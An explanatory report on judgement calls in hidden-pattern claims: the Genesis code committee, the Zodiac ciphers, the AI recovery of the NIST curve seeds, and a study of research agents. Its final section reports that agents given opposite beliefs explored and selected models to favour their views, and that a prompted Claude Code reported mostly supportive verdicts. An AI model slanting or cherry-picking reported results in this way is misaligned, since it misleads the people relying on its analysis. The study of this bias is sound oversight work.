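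*Analyses of the "Gans" Committee Report*, by Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues, collects four essays in which both sides set out their views after the results were in. In his essay, Witztum says that the committee first examined Inbal's rules, but after several meetings decided to collect new data instead. He considered this a mistake, because a new experiment could not show whether Gans's data were sound. The two sides could not agree on a design, so they planned two experiments, and each wrote the instructions for its own.

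Bar-Natan proposed the "fresh" experiment, which left the choice of places and spellings to an expert. Rips proposed the "replicative" experiment, which followed Gans's rules as closely as possible but used human experts instead of encyclopedias. Both experiments kept the rabbis' disputed names, so only the place names were new.

### Keeping the experts independent

The other members considered Furstenberg the most objective of the five and asked him to find the experts. He kept the experts' identities secret from the rest of the committee until the experiments were over, so nobody with an interest in the outcome could advise them. Bar-Natan (2002) adds in *The Gans Report* that the six experts did not know how their data would be analysed, so they could not favour names that would score well.

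At Rips's suggestion, the replicative experiment also divided the work into three stages. One expert would identify where each rabbi was born and died, a second would give the names Jews used for those places at the time, and a third would settle the spelling. The second and third experts would work from a list of places without knowing which rabbi each belonged to.

Furstenberg found this difficult because the second expert needed to know the period to give the right name, but the place and period together were usually enough to guess the rabbi. He therefore left out the period and asked for the names used throughout the history of each Jewish community. This kept the experts separate but made the names less precise.

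For the spelling stage, Rips had written rules for spelling a name from its pronunciation, but the experts said that in most cases they could only infer the pronunciation from old spellings. Furstenberg asked three more experts, each widely read in the Jewish history of one region, which spellings were dominant. He then applied Rips's rules where they fitted.

A positive result required a value below 0.001. Gans says that Diaconis had set the same threshold for the 1994 paper. Gans's own result, 6 in a million, was about 170 times smaller than that threshold. To avoid hindsight, the committee limited its official report to the numerical results and material written before anyone knew them.

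### The results

McKay calculated the results in July 2002, and Witztum confirmed them to within the expected error. Bar-Natan reports 463,406 in a million for the fresh experiment and 578,075 in a million for the replicative one, both ordinary values for a text without a code.

McKay gives 0.463 and 0.617. The first matches Bar-Natan's figure but the second does not, and neither man explains the difference. With a million random re-pairings, chance would rarely move the value by more than 0.002, so the two calculations must have differed in some other way. Bar-Natan's figure is better supported because he reports that Witztum checked it. The conclusion is the same either way, because both figures are hundreds of times above the threshold.

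Bar-Natan posted the results in September 2002, but the official report did not appear until mid-2004. That November, The Panda's Thumb was still accusing the committee of hiding its findings.

### McKay's two further checks

Some defenders blamed the failure on inaccurate data, so McKay tested how much inaccuracy would be needed to cause it. He scrambled the letters in a share of the place names on Gans's original list and reran the experiment, ten times for each of several shares. The result fell to the committee's level only when he scrambled far more names than the number on which the committee's lists differed from Gans's.

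This check assumes that errors fall at random, but Gans's result depended heavily on a few words. If one word accounts for a factor of 60, a few unlucky mistakes could greatly weaken the result. Even so, errors would have to weaken it by a factor of more than 75,000 to explain the committee's figures.

McKay's other check used the place names that Gans had left out. If there is no code and someone picks the high-scoring names from a large set of acceptable ones, the names left over will score worse than chance, just as picking the tallest half of a class leaves the shortest half behind. If the code were real, correct names that Gans had missed should score well, and incorrect ones should score no better or worse than random words.

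The committee's work produced names that did not come from the defenders, so McKay could compare Gans's list with them. For the comparison, he combined both experts' lists with some extra spellings that Furstenberg had generated.

| Place names used | Result per million |
|---|---|
| Gans's full list | 6 |
| Only in Gans's list | 4 |
| Only in the committee's lists | 996,092 |

The names that only Gans used did slightly better than his full list, so the names on which he and the experts agreed contributed nothing to his result. The names he left out did worse than about 99.6% of random pairings, which would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. McKay says only that this gives "some support" to the idea that someone had rejected names that performed badly. He is right to be cautious, because he devised the check after the results were known. But the method is useful for any overseer who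 can get an independent list of the options an analyst had.

### The objections

Bar-Natan and Rips had both resigned by the committee's last meeting, and Lapides refused to sign the report, which left only Aumann and Furstenberg to sign it. Lapides and Witztum objected that the experts had made dozens of errors and that the committee had not followed its own protocol.

| Stage | What the protocol required | What happened, according to Lapides and Witztum |
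|---|---|---|
| Places of birth and death | Only reliably known places, with sources | 14 entries did not match the sources cited for them |
| Names of the communities | At most three names for each place, from the rabbi's time, with sources | The expert received oral instructions, gave more than three names in 18 cases and cited no sources |
| Spelling | An expert marks the pronunciation, then Rips's rules give the spelling | The committee's representatives decided the pronunciation themselves, and 18 of their decisions looked wrong or incomplete |

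Some of the mistakes were beyond dispute. The first expert confused Rabbi Shalom Shar'abi with Rabbi Shalom Shabazi, although he had the full name and the relevant page of the encyclopedia. He said another rabbi was certainly born in a particular Spanish town, but the book he cited said that nobody knows for sure where that rabbi was born. He later admitted six errors. The committee's representatives could not remember exactly what they had asked the three spelling experts to do.

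In the new experiment, the expert was supposed to prepare one list of localities and another of Jewish communities, both with common prefixes such as "the city of". He delivered only the localities, without prefixes. The protocol did not specify how to combine the lists, and after both sides had received the data, Aumann decided to use the plain names. Witztum objected that it was too late for new decisions. He was right in principle, since either side could by then have calculated which option helped it.

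Witztum says he complained about the errors as soon as he saw the lists and refused to take part in any calculation until someone had checked the data. If so, his complaint was not just an excuse for a bad result. By Witztum's account, Aumann acknowledged serious flaws but felt bound to finish the experiments as planned.

#### Witztum's repaired list

Witztum then tried to rescue the fresh experiment. He added three special names for Jewish communities, put two Hebrew words for "community of" in front of the place names, and applied Rips's spelling rules. He calculated two measures for the names with prefixes alone, and the same two for the names with and without prefixes together. The four values ranged from 0.0006 to 0.0061, compared with the original 0.463.

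He had some justification for these changes, because the committee had approved the spelling rules and both prefixes in advance, though only for the replicative experiment. But he decided to apply them to this list after seeing it fail, and he chose the additional names himself. One of them was an acronym for three neighbouring towns, a kind of choice that had made a large difference in Gans's experiment. Multiplying the best of the four values by four gives 0.0024, which misses the threshold even without allowing for the choices he made in the repair.

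### Why the negative result was weaker

Furstenberg wrote that the committee had wanted to make a positive result credible and a negative one decisive, and that the second was much harder. An expert who does not know how the data will be analysed may make many mistakes, but those mistakes would not tend to bring the right names and places together in Genesis, so a strong positive result would have been impressive despite them. A negative result could mean either that there was no code or that the errors had hidden it.

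Suppose a test gives a false positive once in a thousand times and detects a real code half the time. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the code exists by 500, while a negative result only halves them. If better data raised the detection rate to 95%, a negative result would divide the odds by about 20. The committee's secrecy helped keep the false positive rate low, but it did not improve the detection rate and may have lowered it, as with the missing historical periods. McKay's scrambling test gives a rough idea of how well a real effect would survive errors. An overseer could run such a test before the main experiment by planting a known effect in the data and checking whether the procedure finds it.

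*Well, Not Quite Settled*, a Cross-Currents article by a writer sympathetic to the code, argued that the errors had almost guaranteed a negative result. This claim is too strong, because an effect only partly hidden by errors should still have produced values below 0.46 and 0.58. A reader replied that if sloppy work could explain every failure, similar accidents might also explain the original success.

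Aumann treated the experts' mistakes as part of the experiment. The committee wanted to know whether anyone could verify a code with the methods available, which included fallible experts and the people who chose them. He did not see how the committee could have designed the test better in advance. In his view, even someone who dismissed the results because of the errors would be left with the same very unlikely hypothesis the committee started with. Furstenberg thought the experiment close to the best that science could do, but he did not consider the question fully resolved. Nobody knows which events a divine author would choose to encode, so a defender can always say that the test looked for the wrong ones.

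Aumann had followed the research for nearly twenty years and had long thought the case for the code "ironclad". The critics' 1999 paper convinced him that someone could have manipulated the data, though not that anyone had. He could no longer follow the arguments well enough to judge them, so he agreed to chair the committee to settle the question for himself. He expected the results to change almost nobody else's mind. Gans still described the evidence as "overwhelming" in Jewish Action's 2007 interview *Up Close with Harold Gans*.

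Aumann returned to his original view that the code was improbable. He also concluded that the data were "too complex and ambiguous" and required "too many judgment calls" to support meaningful scientific conclusions. This objection applies equally to both the positive results of 1990 and 1994 and the committee's negative ones.

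## Two cipher solutions found with AI: the Zodiac name and the NIST seeds

Cryptologists faced ambiguous data and too many judgement calls long before the Genesis paper. Since the nineteenth century, enthusiasts had claimed that coded messages in Shakespeare's plays proved Francis Bacon was the author. William and Elizebeth Friedman, two leading American codebreakers, reviewed these claims in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957). They asked only whether the ciphers were real, not who wrote the plays.

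The Friedmans required a deciphered text to make sense and be grammatical in some language. They also required a method and key definite enough that anyone else who applied them would get the same text. Many of the Shakespeare solutions made some sense but left too much to the solver's choice. For example, Edwin Durning-Lawrence rearranged the 27 letters of "honorificabilitudinitatibus", a word in *Love's Labour's Lost*, into a Latin sentence meaning "these plays, born of F. Bacon, are preserved for the world". But the same letters can spell "ubi Italicus ibi Danti honor fit", meaning "wherever there is an Italian, Dante is honoured".

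### How much coded text a solution needs

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the unicity distance, the length beyond which a coded text is expected to have only one sensible solution. It equals H/D, where H is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy of the language per letter. If all keys are equally likely, H is the base-2 logarithm of their number, the same measure in bits that applies to an analyst's free choices.

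Redundancy arises because most strings of letters are not English. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂(26) = 4.7 bits, while a letter of English carries only about 1.5, because the letters before it make it partly predictable. The difference is about 3.2 bits, so each letter of coded text rules out roughly eight in nine of the remaining wrong keys.

A simple substitution cipher always replaces a given letter with the same letter or symbol. It has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so the key has an entropy of 88.4 bits. Dividing by 3.2 gives a unicity distance of about 28 letters. A solver who finds a readable solution to a 200-letter cipher of this kind can be confident that it is right, but a ten-letter cipher has many readable solutions. Each further choice open to the solver, such as reading the letters in a different order, increases the key's entropy and the length of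 text needed.

### The Zodiac's 13 symbols

A killer who called himself the Zodiac murdered at least five people around San Francisco in 1968 and 1969 and sent letters and ciphers to newspapers. In April 1970 he sent the *San Francisco Chronicle* a letter with the words "My name is", followed by 13 letters and symbols. Replacing each different symbol with its own number gives 1 2 3 4 5 6 5 7 5 8 3 1 7. One symbol occurs three times, three occur twice and four occur once.

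In December 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Alex Baber, a self-taught codebreaker from West Virginia, had found a name in the Zodiac killer's cipher. According to *An amateur codebreaker may have just solved the Black Dahlia and Zodiac* (Goffard, 2025), Baber used AI to generate 71 million possible 13-letter names. He then spent nine months checking them against military, marriage, census and other public records, and removed men who did not match witnesses' descriptions of the killer's height and race. This left 185 names, then 14, and finally "Marvin Merrill".

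That was an alias of Marvin Margolis, whom police had questioned about the murder of Elizabeth Short, the "Black Dahlia", in Los Angeles in 1947. Baber concluded that Margolis had killed Short and was also the Zodiac. Margolis died in 1993, and nobody charged him with any of these murders.

#### How many names would fit

The letter counts in "Marvin Merrill" match the symbol counts in the cipher. R occurs three times, M, I and L twice each, and the other four letters once. But the cipher's first and twelfth symbols are the same, while the name's first and twelfth letters are M and L. The solution therefore has to rearrange the symbols as well as replace them. A report carried by the radio station WFMD describes a number sequence that does the rearranging.

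A rough calculation suggests that about eight of Baber's 71 million names would fit the cipher. It assumes that the names were a general list, not yet compared with the cipher, and that letters occur in names about as often as in ordinary English, in random order. About a tenth of 13-letter names, or 7 million of those on the list, would then repeat letters the right number of times. Such a set of repeats can be arranged over 13 places in 900,900 ways, only one of which matches the cipher.

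Letting the solver rearrange the symbols makes the test much weaker. Suppose the symbols are in rows across seven columns, and the solver may put the columns in any order. The 7! = 5,040 possible orders add log₂(5,040) = 12.3 bits of choice, enough to offset the evidence from nearly four of the cipher's 13 letters.

| What the solver may do | Names on the list that would fit |
|---|---|
| Read the symbols as written, with one symbol per letter | about 8 |
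| Read them as written, but let several symbols stand for one letter | about 100 |
| Put seven columns in any order, with one symbol per letter | about 40,000 |
| Put the symbols in any order, with one symbol per letter | about 7 million |

The Zodiac's longer ciphers used several symbols for common letters, and the letters in real names are not in random order, so each of these figures could be several times too high or too low. Still, the cipher alone is not enough to identify one name among 40,000. Baber must have narrowed the list mostly with biographical records, which help only if the killer put his name in the cipher and the witnesses described him correctly. In an earlier cipher, which a California couple solved in 1969, the killer wrote that he would not give his name.

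#### The case for the solution

Some well-qualified people support Baber's solution. The crime writer Michael Connelly asked Ed Giorgio, the former chief codemaker and codebreaker of the US National Security Agency (NSA), to examine it. Giorgio told Goffard that he had easily debunked many similar claims but all of Baber's work checked out. Two other former NSA mathematicians, Patrick Henry and Rich Wisniewski, also endorsed the solution. Henry then found that the key word "Elizabeth" generated the cipher.

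The key word could be important evidence. If the name implies one order of the seven columns, an unrelated word would have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of producing that order. But Henry found the key word after he knew the name, so its strength as evidence depends on how many words he could have accepted and how many ways he could have applied them. Thirty words connected with Short, each applied in ten ways, would give a 6% chance of a match. If the key word also determined which symbol stands for which letter, with no further choices, a chance match would be far less likely.

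The name "Marvin Merrill" also belongs to Margolis, a suspect in another famous murder, the Short case. This link could be stronger evidence still if Baber had known nothing about Margolis until his search ended with that name, but Goffard writes that Baber has worked since 2021 to prove a connection between the two cases. With a dated log of the search, readers could check when the name first came up and whether Baber chose any of the filters after that.

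Two retired Los Angeles homicide detectives, Rick Jackson and Mitzi Roberts, think Margolis was probably responsible for both sets of murders. They note that he had lived with Short for 12 days, had worked as a Navy medical corpsman and had changed his name. His 1992 drawing of a woman also has the name "Elizabeth" on it and, they say, the word "Zodiac" hidden in the shading. That word is visible only through image filters, which someone had to choose. The drawing resembles Short's injuries, but photographs of her body had been public since the mid-1980s.

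Baber also used AI to find a newspaper advertisement showing that the place where he thinks Short died was then the Zodiac Motel. This too would be more impressive if we knew how many other motels, streets and businesses he had considered.

#### The case against it

The Decipherist's *A Forensic Teardown of the Baber-Margolis Theory* objects that neither Baber's method nor the verification by the former NSA staff has been published. The article is hostile and attacks Baber personally, but this objection is important because nobody can check whether the method is repeatable, as the Friedmans required, without knowing every step.

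Giorgio told Goffard that any other solution was less likely by orders of magnitude. To support that claim, he would need to compare this name with the thousands of others that might fit the cipher. Experts who check a finished solution can confirm that its steps are consistent, as the rabbis did with the names in the Genesis experiment, but they may never see the other possible solutions.

Larry Harnisch, a former *Los Angeles Times* copy editor who has long studied the Short case, disputes the choice of suspect rather than the cipher. He cites a police report that cleared Margolis because of his work and his whereabouts while Short was missing. Roberts answers that the investigators had the wrong timeline. Goffard adds that the report gives no details of the alibi and that Margolis remained an active suspect afterwards. Roberts does not expect the Los Angeles police to ever take a position,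 and the FBI declined to comment to Fox News.

Baber could test his method by running it on shuffled versions of the 13 symbols, using the same public records. If most of the shuffled versions also led to a man with a suspicious past, the original result would be only weak evidence that he had found the Zodiac's name.

### The Zodiac's 340-symbol cipher

A longer Zodiac cipher shows what a decisive solution looks like. The killer sent its 340 symbols to the *Chronicle* in November 1969, and nobody could read them for 51 years. *The Zodiac's "340 Cipher" has been solved* (Butterfield, 2020) announced the solution in December 2020 on a website about the case. The American programmer David Oranchak, the mathematician Sam Blake and the Belgian programmer Jarl Van Eycke solved it.

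They also had to rearrange the symbols before replacing them. Blake produced about 650,000 possible reading orders, and Van Eycke's program searched each one for a readable substitution. One order gave a few recognisable phrases. The solvers used these to work out that the killer had divided the text into sections and written much of it diagonally, moving one row down and two columns across at each step.

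The cipher has 63 different symbols, each of which could stand for any of 26 letters, so the substitution key has at most 63 × 4.7 = 296 bits. The 650,000 reading orders add 19 bits. Dividing the total of 315 bits by 3.2 gives a unicity distance of about 99 letters. Even if the reading order added 190 bits instead of 19, the unicity distance would be 152 letters, less than half the length of the cipher.

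Searching so many orders used up only about six letters' worth of evidence. The solvers also had to allow for several of the killer's mistakes, which gave them more freedom, but they had over 200 letters to spare. Other people could rerun the decipherment, and the FBI confirmed it. The text also fits an outside event. Its writer denies being the caller on a television show, and a man claiming to be the Zodiac had phoned such a show about two weeks before the killer mailed the cipher. The message does not contain the killer's name.

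### The unexplained seeds in a security standard

In October 2026 an AI system solved a different kind of puzzle, whose answer was a set of numbers that anyone could recompute. The numbers belong to a digital signature standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2000. Websites and software use digital signatures to prove that data come from the right source.

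These signatures depend on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated with remainders after division by a large prime number. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that nearly every value of b should be secure as far as anyone knows, but in principle someone could choose a weak one. The standard therefore derives b from a 160-bit number called a seed, using a hash function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can control the output.

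Hashing does not stop a designer from trying many seeds and keeping one that gives a weak curve, just as someone could have picked favourable names for the Genesis experiment. The NSA supplied the seeds and never explained them. Suspicion grew because the agency had put a hidden weakness, or backdoor, in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

#### The passphrase story

The best-known explanation of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied them. He told the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein in 2014 that they came from hashing a humorous English message, but he had forgotten the exact words. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* includes one version of the story in which the phrase was something like "Jerry deserves a raise." Solinas had tried every similar phrase he could think of, without success. He died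 in early 2023.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced the bounty that October. He suggested using password-cracking software to guess the phrase. He warned that the phrase might end with a full stop or a new line, that the counter after it might be in decimal or binary, and that the second-hand recollections might be wrong in some details.

This freedom would have been harmless, because a phrase either produces the 160-bit seed or does not. Someone who tried a trillion phrases (40 bits of search) would have had about a 1 in 2¹²⁰ chance of a false match. The main risk was that the searchers were looking in the wrong place.

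#### How Claude found the generator

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that an internal version of the company's AI model Claude had found the answer in less than half an hour. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee who posed the problem did not mention the passphrase theory. Other Anthropic employees had earlier pursued that theory and found nothing.

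Leaving the passphrase story out of the prompt may have helped Claude consider other explanations. But the story had been public for years, so Claude may have known it already. One successful run also cannot show whether Claude would have failed with the story in its prompt.

Claude guessed that the seeds came from a standard random number generator of the 1990s. Such generators compute each output from the one before. Claude wrote a program to check whether parts of each seed looked like successive outputs (Owen, 2026, *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*). Claude noticed that when some seeds were divided into five 32-bit blocks, every block started with a zero bit. This fits lrand48, a generator in the C standard library that returns 31-bit numbers.

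Anthropic puts the chance of at least four of the ten NIST seeds having this pattern at 1 in 5,810. That figure allows for looking at all ten seeds, but not for the other patterns Claude might have noticed, such as repeated digits or a zero at the end of each block, so at this stage the pattern was a good lead but not proof.

The proof came from how the generator works. It keeps a hidden 48-bit number, called its state, and calculates the next state by multiplying by a fixed constant, adding 11 and keeping the last 48 bits. The four seeds with the zeros belong to a different type of curve. For the five main NIST curves, the NSA's program had kept only one byte from each output, so most of each state was missing. Claude recovered the states with lattice reduction, a standard algebraic method for this kind of problem.

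The generator can run backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude stepped it back to the starting states and found that each contained a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970. For the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the timestamp was 01:52:34 Universal Time on 16 August 1997. Starting from that state, the original program took each successive 20 bytes as a candidate seed, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

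#### The chance of a false match

A generator with enough settings will eventually produce almost any short number, so the size of this search matters too. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or 26 bits of choice. No published seed came later than position 7,026, so allowing 8,192 positions adds 13 bits. If Claude also tried a million different generators and ways of turning their output into seeds, that would add another 20 bits. The total is 59 bits, but 160 bits have to match, so the chance of a false match is about 2⁵⁹⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰¹, or 4 × 10⁻³¹.

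This still understates the search, because lattice reduction can find a suitable state among all 2⁴⁸ possibilities without trying them one by one. Counting 48 bits for the state, instead of 39 for the time and position, is therefore safer and raises the chance for a single seed to 2⁻⁹², or about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. The same generator needed only six timestamps to reproduce ten seeds, the five from NIST and five from an earlier banking-industry standard.

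The three puzzles can be compared by setting the evidence in each against the solver's freedom.

| Puzzle | Bits of evidence | Bits of choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zodiac, 13 symbols, with seven columns in any order | 23 | 38 | −15 |
| Zodiac, 340 symbols | 1,088 | 315 | +773 |
| Seed of P-256 | 160 | 68 | +92 |

A random name has about a 1 in 9 million chance of fitting the repeats in the 13 symbols, but there are 71 million names and 5,040 column orders to choose from. About 40,000 names would therefore fit, which leaves the evidence 15 bits short of identifying one. For the P-256 seed, an overseer doesn't need to know how many generators Claude tried, because even a million times the assumed number would leave 72 bits to spare.

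#### Valsorda's check

Valsorda reimplemented the algorithm in another programming language. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), he lists the timestamp and position of every seed for the five main NIST curves and the five from the banking standard. He calls the generator drand48 rather than lrand48, but the two functions use the same 48-bit state and differ only in how they return the result. Anthropic's team gave the bounty to charity, which tripled it to $36,864.

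An old document also fits the recovered dates. *Safe ECC usage*, a message on a mailing list for internet security engineers, describes a web search that found the P-256 seed, along with the P-192 seed, in a draft standard dated 17 November 1997. The recovered timestamps for these two seeds are from August and May of that year, both before the draft. A 1998 timestamp for either seed would have seriously weakened Claude's explanation.

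### What remains unexplained

The generator also produced valid seeds that the NSA skipped. Valsorda found 21 valid candidates up to the last published seed in each run, but the standards used only ten of them. For P-256, the 876th candidate would have worked as well as the 1,842nd. He and Anthropic's team considered several explanations, including a bug that rejected good curves about half the time, but found none that fitted well.

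These omissions matter because someone at the NSA could still have chosen among timestamps and candidates. Valsorda calculated that being able to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 valid candidates would give "barely 30 bits" of freedom in choosing the seed. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed 70 bits, which means trying 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as many seeds.

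Cook writes that Anthropic's researchers showed the curves had no backdoor. In the Russian security news article *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, Antipov (2026) calls a backdoor much less plausible but not mathematically excluded. Antipov's reading is better, because 30 bits would still be enough to find a weakness that affected one curve in a billion. But Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that researchers would probably have already discovered a weakness that common, and Valsorda finds their argument convincing.

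Claude explained four of the seeds less completely. They are for curves of another type, which few people use, and they also came from the generator, but their timestamps give dates in February 1984. Doubling the timestamps gives 17 April 1998, two weeks after the P-224 seed. Anthropic suggests that the program had halved the clock reading. This is an adjustment made after seeing the data, and about one in 136 random starting values would also land in 1997 or 1998 when doubled. The dates of these four seeds are therefore much less certain than their origin in the generator.

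The seed for a fifth curve of this type, B-163, is still unexplained. Its first 32-bit block begins with a one, so it lacks the pattern that revealed the origin of the others. Each curve also has a base point, a fixed point from which users calculate their public keys. Claude traced the base point of P-192 to the random number generator in an old software library, FreeLIP, but those of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 remain unexplained.

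## Agents with opposite beliefs analysing the same data

Nobody can list every defensible way to analyse a survey. An analyst has to decide which answers to combine, which countries to include and which model to fit, and each decision can change the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao and colleagues used research agents to map these choices. They gave agents opposite beliefs to see how far their conclusions would diverge, then used the analyses the agents had discarded to judge how unusual a reported result is.

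### The experiment

The agents worked on four questions: whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes, how coffee relates to health, whether social media use is linked to poor mental health in teenagers, and whether gut bacteria are linked to body mass index. For the immigration question, they had figures on immigration to each country and answers from about 152,000 people in an international survey, collected in five waves between 1985 and 2016.

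For each question, Miao and colleagues wrote two opposed personas, which are short descriptions of a researcher for the agent to adopt. One immigration persona described a researcher who wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration weakens public support for redistribution. The other described a researcher who wanted much looser laws and believed that immigration may even increase support for social programmes. Both ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither included an instruction to look for a particular result. Twenty agents worked with each persona, for a total of 160 runs over the four questions. Every run used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

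Each run had ten rounds, and the agent fitted ten statistical models in each round. It had to vary seven kinds of choice: the outcome, the measure of exposure (such as immigration), the statistical method, the sample, the period, the construction of variables and the factors to adjust for. It could see its earlier results when it planned the next round. After 100 models, it picked one as its main finding and wrote a script to reproduce it. A run cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per model.

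Another agent then checked the statistics of the chosen model and repaired them where necessary. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, reviewed each analysis for any remaining error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy, and passed 86% of the reports. Miao and colleagues also showed each of ten analyses per question to three people with PhD-level training in statistics. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%).

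The agents with opposite beliefs nevertheless reported different and often contradictory conclusions. The reviewers could catch a bad analysis, but they had little chance of noticing that an agent had picked a good one for its result, because they saw a description of one model and not the 99 others. They were also instructed, reasonably, not to count the choice of a different defensible measure or sample as a mistake.

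Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey wave, which broke any systematic link with attitudes to welfare. Agents given personas with opposite beliefs still reported different effects. On average, 100 independent tests on noise would produce two or three significant positive results and as many negative ones, so either persona would have a result to report. The models in a run overlap, so the actual counts would vary more from one shuffled dataset to another.

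The gap also remained when Codex did the analyses instead of Claude Code, and when Miao and colleagues prescribed the measures of both immigration and welfare support. The second result rules out the simplest explanation, that the two sides were answering different questions.

The experiment's results apply most directly when a user gives an agent a strong opinion and has it try many models. They do not show how biased an agent is by default. The prompt for the pro-immigration persona included the sentence "You approach empirical analysis from this perspective", and every round began with a reminder of that perspective. The agents also had to try 100 models, whether or not they saw a need for them.

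### The human benchmark

According to Miao and colleagues, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposite views. The human figures come from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, for which Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams of social scientists to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. The teams used the same international survey as the agents, and 71 of them produced numerical results, from 1,253 models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Of the teams' 89 written conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data.

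Breznau and colleagues found no significant association between these results and what the researchers had believed beforehand. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. Before the teams saw any data, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. On average, pro-immigration teams estimated that a rise of one percentage point in the immigrant share increased support for social programmes by 1.4 percentage points, while anti-immigration teams estimated a decrease of 1.9 points. The difference grew from 3.3 to 8.5 points when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, size and experience.

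Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 study missed this effect because it compared teams that had made similar modelling choices. If researchers' opinions influence their results through those choices, comparing such teams removes the effect. Borjas and Breznau traced 68% of the difference to combinations of five decisions, including whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net migration in a year).

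The evidence is thin, however, because only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration. It also depends on the adjustment for discipline. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) report that the coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis of bias. When they restored these estimates, the effect was no longer significant. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to change their original conclusions.

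The 72% figure is also a problem because it compares agents with a political opinion to people with a scientific expectation. Miao and colleagues labelled a human team anti-immigration if it had expected the hypothesis to be true, and pro-immigration if it had expected it to be false, whatever the team's opinion of immigration laws. But a researcher can welcome immigrants and still expect immigration to weaken support for welfare. The 2022 study also found no significant association between such expectations and the teams' results. If the human gap is partly chance, 72% of it does not mean much. The gap between the agents themselves does not depend on this comparison, since Miao and colleagues assigned the beliefs and kept everything else the same.

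### Exploration and selection

An agent's belief can influence its report in two ways. The agent may explore more models of the kind that favour its view, or it may look back over the models it has tried and select one that favours its view to report. Selection is close to p-hacking. Exploration is closer to the "garden of forking paths" that Gelman and Loken described, because the agent may sincerely think that each new model improves on the last.

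Miao and colleagues separated exploration from selection by tracking the gap between the personas through each run. They averaged the ten estimates in each round, then averaged over the 20 agents with the same persona. They counted growth in the gap from the first round to the tenth as exploration, and any further growth from the tenth round to the final reports as selection. For example, if the gap is 0.002 in the first round, 0.005 in the tenth and 0.020 in the final reports, exploration accounts for 0.003 and selection for 0.015.

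The remaining 0.002 in this example comes from models the agents chose before they had seen any results, so an overseer could not remove it by hiding the results from them. The split is only approximate, because an agent may pick its final model from any round, not just the tenth.

If the bias comes from selection, an overseer can detect it from the run log by comparing the reported result with the average of the other 99. If it comes from exploration, all 100 results may lean the same way, and the overseer needs runs by agents with other beliefs to detect it.

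Belief can also change how a researcher reads a result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment on the same immigration question, in which researchers prompted Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis. Its estimates hardly changed, but the share of its verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. A check on the estimates alone would miss this kind of bias. People also differ in how they read numbers. In the study by Breznau and colleagues, the share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

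### A curve of 4,392 analyses

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices: variables, sample, model and test. A specification curve plots the results of many specifications, in order of size, for the same data. Researchers used to list the choices by hand, so the curve showed only the alternatives that one team had thought of. Miao and colleagues took the choices for their curve from the agents' logs.

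For the immigration question, they added 20 runs with a neutral persona to the 40 with opposed ones. The 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed the methodological review. Their median estimate was −0.0017, meaning that a rise of one percentage point in the immigrant share goes with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in support for welfare. The estimate was negative in 71% of the specifications and positive in the rest.

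The choice of immigration measure had the most influence on whether the estimate was positive or negative. Miao and colleagues report this influence using odds ratios, which compare the odds of a positive estimate with and without a given choice, adjusting for the other choices.

| Choice | Odds ratio for a positive estimate | If the chance was 50% without this choice, it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration as a stock | 0.11 | 10% |
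| Immigration as a flow | 5.3 | 84% |
| All countries pooled | 1.4 | 58% |
| Comparison only within each country over time | 0.75 | 43% |

The agents favoured choices that tended to support their beliefs. Pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows that anti-immigration agents had, though the margin of error runs from 1.1 to 4.4. They were also less likely to use stocks. Across all the choices in the curve, the more pro-immigration agents preferred a choice, the more positive its results tended to be (correlation 0.72). This is evidence of exploration because it covers everything the agents tried, not only what they reported.

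No single choice fully determined the sign, but the combination nearly did. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict the sign from a description of the specification. Given one positive and one negative specification it had not seen, the program would tell which was which 92% of the time. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the test held out individual specifications rather than whole runs, and the program may have trained on near-copies of the ones it had to predict. Even so, the result suggests that someone who knows the data well can steer towards a conclusion without running many models.

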